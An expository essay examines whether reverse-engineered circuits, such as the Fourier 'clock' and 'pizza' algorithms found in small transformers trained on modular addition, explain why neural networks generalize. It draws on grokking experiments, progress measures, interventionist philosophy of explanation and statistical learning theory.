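# Whether reverse-engineered circuits explain why neural networks generalize

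## What is to be explained, and what counts as explaining it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, also called weights. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. No programmer writes the procedure that the trained network uses to reach its answers, and for most networks nobody knows what that procedure is. Yet trained networks often do well on inputs that were not among their training examples, which is called generalization. People train networks for this ability, since they already have the answers to the training examples.

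Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineer trained networks to find out how they compute. A circuit is a part of a network, together with the computation by which it produces some behaviour. For some small networks, researchers have recovered the algorithm the network uses. People who disagree about whether such a finding explains why the network generalizes, or only describes what training produced, are often answering different questions. One small task is enough to show how these questions differ.

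The task is modular addition. To add two numbers modulo a whole number p, you add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks use p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 100, the remainder is just the last two digits, so 64 + 71 gives 35. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs, so the whole task fits in a table. Suppose an experimenter trains a small network on a training set of 3,000 randomly chosen pairs and keeps the other 7,000 as the test set.

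Training could produce two very different networks. One has memorized the 3,000 training answers pair by pair and guesses the rest, getting about one in a hundred of those right. The other has learned something about remainders that holds for every pair, so it fills in the 7,000 blanks correctly. Both get every training pair right, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. There are $100^{7000}$ ways to complete the table that agree with the training data, and only one is addition.

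Small networks on this task sometimes go through both conditions in turn. The network fits its training pairs early while its test accuracy stays poor. If the experimenter keeps training long after that, test accuracy climbs until it is nearly perfect. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Experimenters usually train such networks with weight decay, a penalty that pushes the parameters toward smaller values.

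*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), gives one example of what such a network learned. A small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) learned to add using a strategy built from Fourier transforms, whereas people might use simple carries. Researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect.

### Three readings of "why does it generalize?"

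Ask why the adding network generalizes, and the sentence has at least three readings.

The mechanism question is how this network, with its current weights, gets the right answer for a pair that was not in its training set. An answer will mention parts of the network and what they do to the two input numbers. The training question is why training produced this network rather than a memorizer, which would have fitted the training set just as well. An answer has to mention something about the training, such as the choice of examples, the penalty on large weights, the starting values, or the update rule. The breadth question is why this general sort of training yields networks that generalize on so many tasks, including those involving photographs and text. The answer cannot depend on anything specific to remainders.

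We can answer one of these questions without answering the others. If someone typed the finished weights into a second machine by hand, the copy would add correctly for the same reasons as the original, but no training process would have selected its weights. Everything we learn from the circuit about the original is also true of the copy, so the circuit alone cannot explain why training produced those weights. Conversely, an experimenter who never looks inside the network could discover that runs with weight decay generalize and runs without it do not. She would know something about why training turned out as it did, but not how the network adds. Someone who knew both things about modular addition might still be unable to explain why a network generalizes to new photographs.

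The toy task is useful because it has only 10,000 possible input pairs, so anyone can run them all through the network and count the mistakes. That count already establishes that the network generalizes, so an explanation has to do more than make high accuracy look likely.

### Parts, histories and interventions

Philosophers of science draw a distinction that matches the one between the mechanism question and the training question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon separated the etiological side of explanation, which traces an event's causal history, from the constitutive side, which describes the internal causal mechanisms that account for the event's nature. For the adding network, a constitutive explanation describes how its parts together perform the addition, and an etiological one describes how it came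 to have those parts.

The standard model of constitutive explanation is the mechanism. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, describe mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". A mechanistic explanation therefore has to identify the parts, what each of them does, and how they are arranged so that their joint activity produces the phenomenon. The word "mechanistic" in interpretability research has the same root. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term to causal mechanisms, where a mechanism is a function that turns some variables of a model (causes) into others (effects). They add that some recent authors reserve the term for a complete causal pathway from input to output.

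A true account of a network's internal workings can still fail to meet this standard. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could write an entire language model as a single composite function, with every multiplication included. The formula would be exact but useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. It would redescribe the behaviour without showing which parts of the function make a difference to what.

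James Woodward's interventionist account of causation centres on the idea of "making a difference". As Millière and Buckner state his criterion, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. Researchers can often train a small auxiliary program, called a probe, to read some quantity off a network's internal activity. This shows that the information is present, but under Woodward's criterion it is a mistake, and a common one, to conclude that the network uses it. Showing that requires changing the activity and watching the output.

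Interventionism is compatible with the other two kinds of explanation, constitutive and etiological, because it specifies what evidence a causal claim needs and both kinds contain causal claims. Constitutive explanations raise a difficulty, because the circuit's running is the network's adding, not a separate event that causes it. Craver's remedy, mutual manipulability, requires that changing the part change what the whole does, and vice versa. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver and Glennan, 2021) presents this as an extension of Woodward's account to experiments that cross levels. In the adding network, damaging the supposed circuit should spoil the sums, and giving the network a different sum should alter the circuit's activity as the hypothesis predicts.

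### Two places to intervene

Researchers can test the mechanism question by intervening on the trained network. The crudest method is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and measuring the effect on the output. If test accuracy collapses when the supposed circuit is removed, and survives when everything else is removed, the circuit is what produces correct answers on unseen pairs. But ablation can also make a network fail simply because its later layers now receive values unlike any they received in training. A more informative experiment tests a specific prediction. Suppose the network is run on 64 and 71, but the component that supposedly carries the sum is overwritten with the values it takes for 10 and 20. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 35 to 30, so a drop in accuracy alone would not support it.

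Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, express the same demand as faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, but explanatorily faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activity, layer by layer. The distinction is important for modular addition because any correct method, including one that carries digits, reproduces the outputs of a perfect network.

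Such experiments all begin after training has stopped. They never vary the training run, so by Woodward's criterion they can't show what about the run made a difference. To test an answer to the training question, an experimenter has to change the conditions of training and train again. She might switch off weight decay or enlarge the training set, keep everything else the same, and see which kind of network results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give an example from language in *Position*, a conference paper urging researchers to study training. Qin and colleagues trained models on data of varying syntactic complexity and found that the composition of the data determined whether a model learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

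Training starts from random weights, and two runs that differ only in the random seed can end differently, so such experiments should compare the distribution of outcomes over many runs. Woodward's criterion allows for this because it refers to the probability distribution of Y. The question an experiment answers also depends on what is held fixed. Biderman and colleagues show this with data attribution, which tries to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. One family of methods considers what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while another holds the actual run fixed and estimates how each example affected that particular model. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the two.

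The distinction between the two places to intervene also helps clarify the word "descriptive". Biderman and colleagues call most mechanistic interpretability "fundamentally descriptive" because it identifies the computations a model performs but not why they developed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count interpretability as a search for mechanistic explanations, and report that philosophers use "descriptive" for the opposite category, models that don't aim to capture causal structure at all. Both can be right about the same circuit. A well-tested circuit for modular addition explains how the network adds, but it is only a very detailed description when the question is how the network came about.

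### Explaining by the class instead of the member

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from samples works, offers a different type of explanation. It is based on the hypothesis class, the set of all functions the learning procedure could have returned, rather than on the particular network that training produced. For a neural network, the hypothesis class contains every function that some setting of its weights can express.

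*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory. It assumes that training examples and future inputs come independently from the same unknown distribution. The generalization gap of each function in the class is the difference between its error rate on the training sample and its error rate on the distribution. The theory's central result applies to classes of limited capacity, meaning roughly those not flexible enough to fit every possible set of labels. For a large enough sample, it is highly probable that all functions in such a class have small gaps simultaneously, so the training error of whichever function the learner picks will be a fair guide to its error on the distribution.

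An explanation built on this bound is that the network does well on new inputs because it did well on its training sample and came from a class of functions for which performance on the sample and on new inputs rarely differs much. This explanation does not mention the circuit, and the bound would hold equally for a network that adds by Fourier transforms and one that adds by carries. It would also hold for any data distribution, so it applies more widely than any account of a single network. However, a small gap between performance on the sample and on new inputs does not show whether the class contains a good function.

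This explanation has a problem with large networks, which is why the breadth question is still open. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss at length, Zhang and co-workers replaced the labels of an image collection with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but failed on new images, since there was nothing to learn. The same networks, given the true labels, fitted those as well and did generalize. Even the part of the class that the training algorithm reaches is therefore not simple, because if it were, training error on the random labels would have been high. The theorem is still true, but its guarantee doesn't apply to these networks because the class isn't simple enough to meet its condition.

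Newer proposals instead appeal to the training algorithm's bias toward some of the functions that fit the data over others. For linear models, stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, provably selects the fitting solution with the smallest norm, a measure of the overall size of the parameters. Theorists then describe this as a preference for simple models and say that simple models generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step. The classical theorem connects generalization to the simplicity of a class of functions, and they know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of an individual function. In their view, theorists now appeal to simplicity where they used to have a proof. The objection applies equally to the adding network. If weight decay favours small weights, that still does not explain why a network with small weights should correctly add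 pairs it never saw.

### What the field says it explains

Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization. They contrast it with older interpretability work on why a model made a particular decision. The newer work studies how a model solved a general class of problems, on the hypothesis that generalization comes from computation shared across many inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go as far as to say that explaining a neural network means explaining how, and in which ways, it generalizes.

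That is the mechanism question, and the definition covers nothing more. "Mechanisms underlying generalization" does not mean an account of why deep learning generalizes. The review does list predicting when a model might acquire a specific ability among the field's goals, and that bears on the training question.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that interpretability has generally prioritized describing the mechanisms that trained networks have learned, and that how and why these mechanisms form remains a rich opportunity for research. They name exceptions, including work on grokking. They propose a mathematical "learning mechanics" of the training process, related to circuit research as physics is to biology, and hope it will explain circuits as evolution explained anatomy. The papers in this debate share authors, so they don't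 represent two hostile camps. Stella Biderman, lead author of the complaint about descriptive work, also co-wrote the review that defines the field by generalization, and Eric Michaud co-wrote both the review and the learning-mechanics paper.

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about what a network learned from opacity about how it came to learn it. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who cite him, judge that the second kind is more closely connected to the problem of generalization, because understanding a training process includes understanding why it yields models that generalize. A circuit mostly reduces the first kind. By their measure, then, a field that defines itself by generalization has worked mostly on the kind of opacity less closely connected to that problem, though this reflects their focus on the statistical puzzle of generalization more than any defect in the circuits.

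The deepest doubt comes from Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. Woodward is the philosopher known for interventionism. They distinguish the question of why deep networks generalize from explainable AI, the effort to make a system's route from input to output intelligible to people. They find it "far from obvious" that success in explainable AI would answer the question about generalization. Explainable AI works with variables that humans can recognize, and the features that make networks succeed needn't be recognizable. It also typically concerns the decisions of one particular network, whereas networks of many designs can generalize.

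Batterman and Woodward's own explanation starts with the data. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, with abrupt changes at the edges of objects, and the statistics are much the same at every scale. Gradient descent favours low-norm functions, which are fairly smooth and therefore suit images. The random-label experiment supports this explanation because the network and training bias are the same for true and random labels, so the difference in outcome has to come from the data. Batterman and Woodward also cite 2022 comparisons in which deep networks did worse than tree-based methods on tabular data, which lacks this kind of smoothness.

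Their examples of explainable AI are saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most influenced a classification, and counterfactual explanations, which name the changes to an input that would have altered the output. Extending the doubt to circuits is an inference, and only part of it applies. The worry about human-friendly variables hardly applies to a network that turned out to add by Fourier transforms, since people don't add that way. But the worry about particularity applies fully, because researchers find circuits in one network at a time.

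Simon and colleagues warn that networks will stay obscure to anyone who only looks "under the hood", but circuit research on small tasks may be less open to this criticism than it sounds. They credit it with centring its analyses on the structure of data, whereas much of classical theory used highly simplified models of data. Finding out which regularities a network uses in photographs is a research programme in itself. In modular addition, researchers know the regularity in advance. The numbers run in a circle, so 0 follows p − 1, and a researcher who has the circuit can check whether it uses that fact.

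## The Fourier circuit in a transformer that learned modular addition

The first sign that networks use this fact came with the discovery of grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables, mostly in arithmetic modulo 97. Every number was a separate symbol, so a network could learn the order of the numbers only from the equations. In their best-known run, the task was division and the training set was half of the table. The network reached nearly perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 update steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the held-out equations. Networks took longer to generalize when the training set was smaller. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition,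 the numbers lay around a circle in the order you get by repeatedly adding 8, but the plot did not show how the network used the circle.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered networks that had learned addition modulo 113. Their main network is a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers and an equals sign and produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer. An attention stage brings information about the two numbers together at the equals sign. A stage of 512 neurons then processes this information. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. The training set was a random 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, or about 3,830. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with weight decay. The network soon got every training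 pair right, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs.

### Addition as rotation

If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/p, and adding b means rotating by b's angle. A sum of p or more wraps past the start and lands on its remainder after division by p. The network uses several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each number is k places further round than the one before, so a sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$.

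The algorithm starts with a learned table, the embedding, which gives each number a list of 128 values. Later parts of the network can extract $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ from the list for a, and likewise for b. The network never has to calculate a cosine, because a table with 113 rows can hold any function of the number.

Next, the network combines the two numbers. Write A for the angle $w_k a$ and B for the angle $w_k b$, so that A + B is $w_k(a+b)$. The school identities for the sum of two angles are

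$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

This is the hard step because the identities require multiplication, and most of what a transformer does to its values is add and rescale them. Attention supplies some of the products, because it multiplies one quantity that depends on the inputs by another. More surprisingly, the neurons supply others by setting the negative values of a sum to zero, which creates a product term. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier write-up of the same work, gives the example of 0.5 + cos(kx) + cos(ky). When its negative values are set to zero, the result is close to a formula that includes 0.43 cos(kx)cos(ky).

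The last step scores each candidate answer c by how close it lies to a + b on the circle:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given c, the factors $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers, so the output weights can do this by addition and rescaling alone. The network adds up the scores from its circles, and the logit for c is approximately

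$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where the sum runs over a few frequencies k and each $\alpha_k$ is a constant. Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication.

### A worked case with seven numbers

If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. On the circle with k = 1, the number 5 is at 257 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The number 4 is at 206 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. That is the point at 103 degrees, where 2 is, so we get the right answer without having to subtract 7.

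The scores for the seven possible answers, with every $\alpha_k$ set to 1, are as follows.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to put the right answer first, with 1 against 0.62 for the runner-up. Two frequencies make it 2 against 0.40, because the neighbours that score well on the first circle score badly on the second. With all three, the right answer gets 3 and every other answer gets −0.5. (There are only three frequencies for p = 7, since k = 4, 5 and 6 repeat the cosines of 3, 2 and 1.)

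The margin matters because training reduces the loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, so a correct answer given a low probability still adds to the loss. With p = 113, a single frequency leaves a tiny margin. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network uses five frequencies, and with equal weights their sum is 1.40 for that answer and 5 for the right one. A network could also widen the margin by multiplying one cosine by a very large factor, but this would take large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, give this as the reason for using several frequencies. They found the same kind of solution in a network with 24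 neurons and no attention, adding modulo 67.

### How well the description fits the network

There are 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding has substantial components at only six of them, and that the later parts of the network make significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention patterns, neurons and logits all vary periodically with the input numbers. A random embedding table would contain all frequencies about equally, so this is good evidence that sines and cosines are the right terms for describing the network. It is weak evidence for the rest of the algorithm, because a network that memorizes can also have a periodic embedding. Pearce and colleagues found one in a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing.

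The algorithm also predicts that the output weights respond to only ten patterns of neuron activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A matrix built from those ten patterns differs from the real one by less than 0.55 percent of its size. The activity along each pattern should follow the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$, and this accounts for between 93 and 98 percent of the variance. With only five fitted constants, the cosine formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits, which number about 1.4 million (113 for each of the 12,769 pairs).

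Because a 95 percent fit could still miss whatever makes the answers correct, Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the values from the fitted formula. The test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5 percent that the formula leaves out therefore makes the predictions slightly worse, and the network gets its right answers from the part the formula describes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent.

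These ablations act on the logits, the network's final outputs, so any method that produces the same logits would pass them. The experiments on the neurons give better evidence of how the network computes those logits. The activity of 433 of the 512 neurons closely follows a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the activity of all 433 with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting the ten patterns from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Deleting everything except the ten patterns halved the loss.

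This account is unusually complete, but it has small gaps. Nanda and Lieberum do not know why the embedding includes a sixth frequency that the neurons do not use, or what purpose a group of neurons that never switch off serves.

Nanda and colleagues report that every network they trained with weight decay used some version of the algorithm if it generalized, whether it had one layer or two and whether p was 53, 109 or 113. Four further runs that differed only in their random seed each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. The cosine formula fits some networks less closely, though. It explains between 84 and 92 percent of the variance in the logits of the two-layer networks, and only 64 percent in one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs.

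*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeats the frequency ablation for p = 31 and adds a control that removes the same number of frequencies at random. Its networks depend on their leading frequencies, but those trained in the standard way needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 available to recover 95 percent of their test accuracy. These circuits are much less sparse than one that uses five of 56 frequencies. Other researchers have since found networks that solve the task with a different circuit built from the same sines and cosines, so a periodic embedding does not show which circuit a network uses.

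### Following the circuit through training

Nanda and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout training, so once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it in the earlier copies. They turned two of their ablations into progress measures, quantities that change gradually while accuracy appears to jump.

The restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the terms in a + b at the five key frequencies. A low value means that the circuit alone can already do the task. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies deleted. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern across the table, so they should be spread over all the frequencies, and deleting five should hardly affect them. When the excluded loss rises, the network increasingly relies on the circuit even for pairs it had already memorized.

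The two measures divide the main run into three phases. During memorization, which lasts until about epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss both fall while the restricted loss stays high. The network is fitting its training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, which lasts until about epoch 9,400, the ordinary loss curves are flat, but the excluded loss rises, the restricted loss starts to fall, and the weights shrink. During cleanup, which lasts until about epoch 14,000, the weights shrink sharply and the test loss suddenly drops.

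So the jump in test accuracy comes after the circuit has formed. Late in the plateau, the network contains a working method for adding, but what remains of the memorized solution overrides it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup of these remains to weight decay, since the circuit does the same job with smaller weights. In the four other runs, memorization also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

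The boundaries between the phases depend on the network and on what one measures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three phases, which it attributes to the interplay of loss reduction and weight decay. In its account, however, test accuracy is already approaching 100 percent by the end of the second phase, and the final cleanup phase is very slow.

The measures also involve some hindsight. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. For the main run, calculating the restricted loss at epoch 3,000 requires knowing that the network will end up with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and Lieberum add that they fitted their version of the excluded loss on all of the pairs, so it partly reflects the test data.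 Nanda and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by also calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which doesn't require knowing the final five. The curves looked broadly similar.

### The formula has no term for the training set

If the description of the finished network is accurate, its success on unseen pairs follows from trigonometry. A cosine reaches its maximum only at a whole number of turns, and since p is prime, $k(a+b-c)/p$ is a whole number only when c is the remainder of a + b when divided by p. Every term in the sum therefore peaks at the right answer, and so does the total if the constants are positive. Pearce and colleagues similarly prove that an idealized version of their own network, in which the neurons square their inputs, gives the correct answer the largest logit for every pair.

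A real network matches the formula only approximately, so the argument must also assume that the part of the output the formula leaves out never outweighs the correct answer's margin. Running the network on all 12,769 input pairs shows whether this holds. The circuit answers the mechanism question well because it also identifies which features of the network make it right and what will go wrong if an experimenter damages one of them.

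The formula contains only a, b, c, p, the frequencies and their constants, none of which refers to the training set. The derivation is therefore the same for a pair that the network saw 40,000 times and for one that it never saw. It explains why the network is right on all 12,769 pairs, including the 8,940 or so that were not in the training set.

But generalization is a relation between performance on the training sample and performance elsewhere. If the training set had contained all 12,769 pairs and training had produced the same weights, the circuit would be the same, and so would the explanation of the network's accuracy. Yet there would be no generalization to explain, because no pair would be unseen. An explanation that is equally good whether or not the network generalized can't explain the relation between training and test performance.

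Someone who thinks the circuit does explain generalization can reply that the formula leaves out the training set because the network's method doesn't depend on which pairs were in it. That is also why the network does equally well on training pairs and held-out pairs. A description of a network that had memorized its answers would have to list the training pairs. This reply is correct about the finished network, where the circuit explains why there is almost no generalization gap.

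The Fourier circuit does not explain why fitting 3,830 pairs led to a network that does equally well on the pairs it was not trained on. At epoch 1,400, the network had fitted the training pairs but still did badly on the rest, and the final weights do not show what changed after that.

### Tracking and explaining

Nanda and colleagues use progress measures to track the circuit throughout training, and one of these, excluded loss, is defined on the training pairs. Their full account therefore includes the training set and the training history as well as the final weights. It is less clear that tracking a circuit through training explains why training produced it.

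The measures do explain the delay. Late in the plateau, restricting the logits to the five key frequencies improves the network's performance. So the network already had a way to add, but what remained of memorization made it fail on unseen pairs. The loss curves alone could not have shown this. Beren Millidge had suggested that after the network fits the data, training moves at random among the networks that fit until it reaches one that generalizes. That is hard to reconcile with the measures, which show steady progress towards one circuit over thousands of epochs.

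Still, each value of a progress measure comes from intervening on one saved copy of the network. A series of these values gives a constitutive explanation for each checkpoint, but does not show what moved the network from one checkpoint to the next. Nanda and colleagues suspected weight decay because the weights were falling, but they had to train again to test this. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. In a typical run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Training again gave evidence about why the circuit forms, which tracking alone could not, although the progress measure helped to interpret the result.

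Nanda and colleagues are fairly modest about this part of their work. They say that a progress measure should be "causally linked" to the transition it precedes, and admit that theirs cannot predict when the transition will happen. In the earlier write-up, Nanda was confident about how the network works but called his explanation of how and why it develops "shakier". He later wrote that people overrate the results on grokking, and that the main achievement was proving that such reverse-engineering is possible.

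Later studies give further reasons to distinguish tracking a network's progress from explaining it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports measures that reveal hidden progress on modular addition and related tasks without any analysis of the task, though they are harder to interpret than measures based on the algorithm. If measures that don't rely on Fourier features can also reveal the coming change, then the restricted loss's ability to do so is not evidence that the Fourier circuit explains the change.

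A signal can reliably predict grokking without causing it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) therefore separates its correlational evidence from its interventions. It cites earlier experiments in which boosting the curvature of the loss landscape had no effect on grokking, but suppressing the part of the updates outside the main directions of training prevented it.

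A progress measure can also miss a change in training that an intervention reveals. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers are both even or both odd. They adapted the restricted loss to this task and found that it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss, after a plateau of several thousand epochs. They also restarted training from saved states, changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, and then restored it. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no stable relation to when the network later generalized. Roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 percent, an orderly relation appeared, in which larger increases made the network generalize sooner and larger decreases made it generalize later.

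Lin and Wang saw the same pattern in modular addition. The comparison with the restricted loss comes from only four runs on the parity task, and the main parity experiments used runs selected for a long, clear plateau, so these results don't show that progress measures usually give so little warning. For modular addition, the measures gave thousands of epochs of warning. The pulses do more than track training, because they change its conditions while everything else starts out the same.

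A mathematical derivation could also go beyond tracking. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) starts from an update rule and proves that it can improve a network's features during a plateau. One set of experiments used a network with one hidden layer and p = 31. In all 20 runs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90 percent while the training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a fresh output layer to the hidden features at intervals, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90 percent on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. That is better evidence of hidden progress than the restricted loss, because it doesn't require knowing the final frequencies.

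Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that the features move towards functions of a + b and accuracy on unseen pairs recovers while the training loss stays nearly flat. They derive this from the training rule, whereas Nanda and colleagues only observed it. But the proofs apply to specially constructed starting weights and a simplified training rule, and they do not prove that training from ordinary random weights ever reaches those weights.

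## Two circuits for modular addition that generalize equally well

In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, every network that generalized used some version of the same Fourier algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can also generalize with a different algorithm. They changed the attention stage of a small transformer and trained it to add modulo 59. Some of the networks learned the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which the paper calls the clock, and others learned a different one, which it calls the pizza. Both kinds of network reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

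### Adding angles or averaging points

Both algorithms first place the numbers around several circles with different frequencies. On each circle, the clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying sines and cosines, which attention helps to do.

The pizza instead takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points, which needs only addition and halving. With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ as before, the midpoint is

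$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The first factor depends on the difference and sets how far along the line the midpoint lies. With p = 7 and k = 1, these are the midpoints for the pairs that add up to 2:

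| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231° | 0.22 |

The number 2 sits at 103 degrees, so the line runs at half that angle. The midpoints of the last two pairs land on the opposite side of the centre because their ordinary sum is 9, which goes past the start of the circle. To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle and give the same result at both ends of the line. Absolute values meet both requirements, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and has the same value at t and t + 180°. Neurons that set negative values to zero can easily produce absolute values. The points closer to one such line than to any other form two opposite slices, hence the name.

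On each circle, the clock gives candidate c the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The pizza's score is approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. When two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, as 3 and 6 do, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet and are hard to tell apart. Other circles make up for this. On the circle with k = 2, for example, the midpoint of 3 and 6 is 0.90 from the centre.

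### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues control the attention stage with a number between 0 and 1 called the attention rate. At 1, the network has ordinary attention and computes each position's weight from its inputs. At 0, every position gets the same fixed weight, so the stage can only add the embeddings together. Rates in between mix the two.

Gradient symmetricity is one of two measurements that show which algorithm a trained network uses. It compares how nudging the embedding of a and nudging the embedding of b affect a logit. If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, nudging either one has the same effect, and the measure is 1. In the clock, the effect of nudging one embedding depends on the other, so the two effects generally differ. A typical pizza network scored 0.99 and a typical clock network 0.33.

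Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the average variation in that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by the variation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference accounts for most of the variation, as the pizza's extra factor predicts. The same two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues found support for this reading when they deleted everything except one circle from the pizza network's embedding table. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall, and to zero at particular values of a − b. The pizza formula then explained over 99 percent of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. With three circles left, the pizza network's accuracy was 91.4 percent and the clock network's was 100 percent.

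One-layer networks used the pizza at low attention rates and the clock at high ones. The switch was fairly sharp and happened at a higher attention rate in wider networks. The plots of this switch include only runs that had circular embeddings and reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out pairs, so they show that both algorithms can generalize perfectly, but not that training produces them equally often. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' strict test. Others reached 100 percent accuracy with embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and how those networks add is largely unexplained.

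### What makes a difference to generalization

A pizza network averages points on a circle and gets every unseen pair right. Training again with a higher attention rate gives a network that adds angles instead, and it also gets every unseen pair right. By Woodward's criterion, the choice between averaging and adding angles made no difference to accuracy, so an explanation of the accuracy should leave out that choice and cite something the two networks share.

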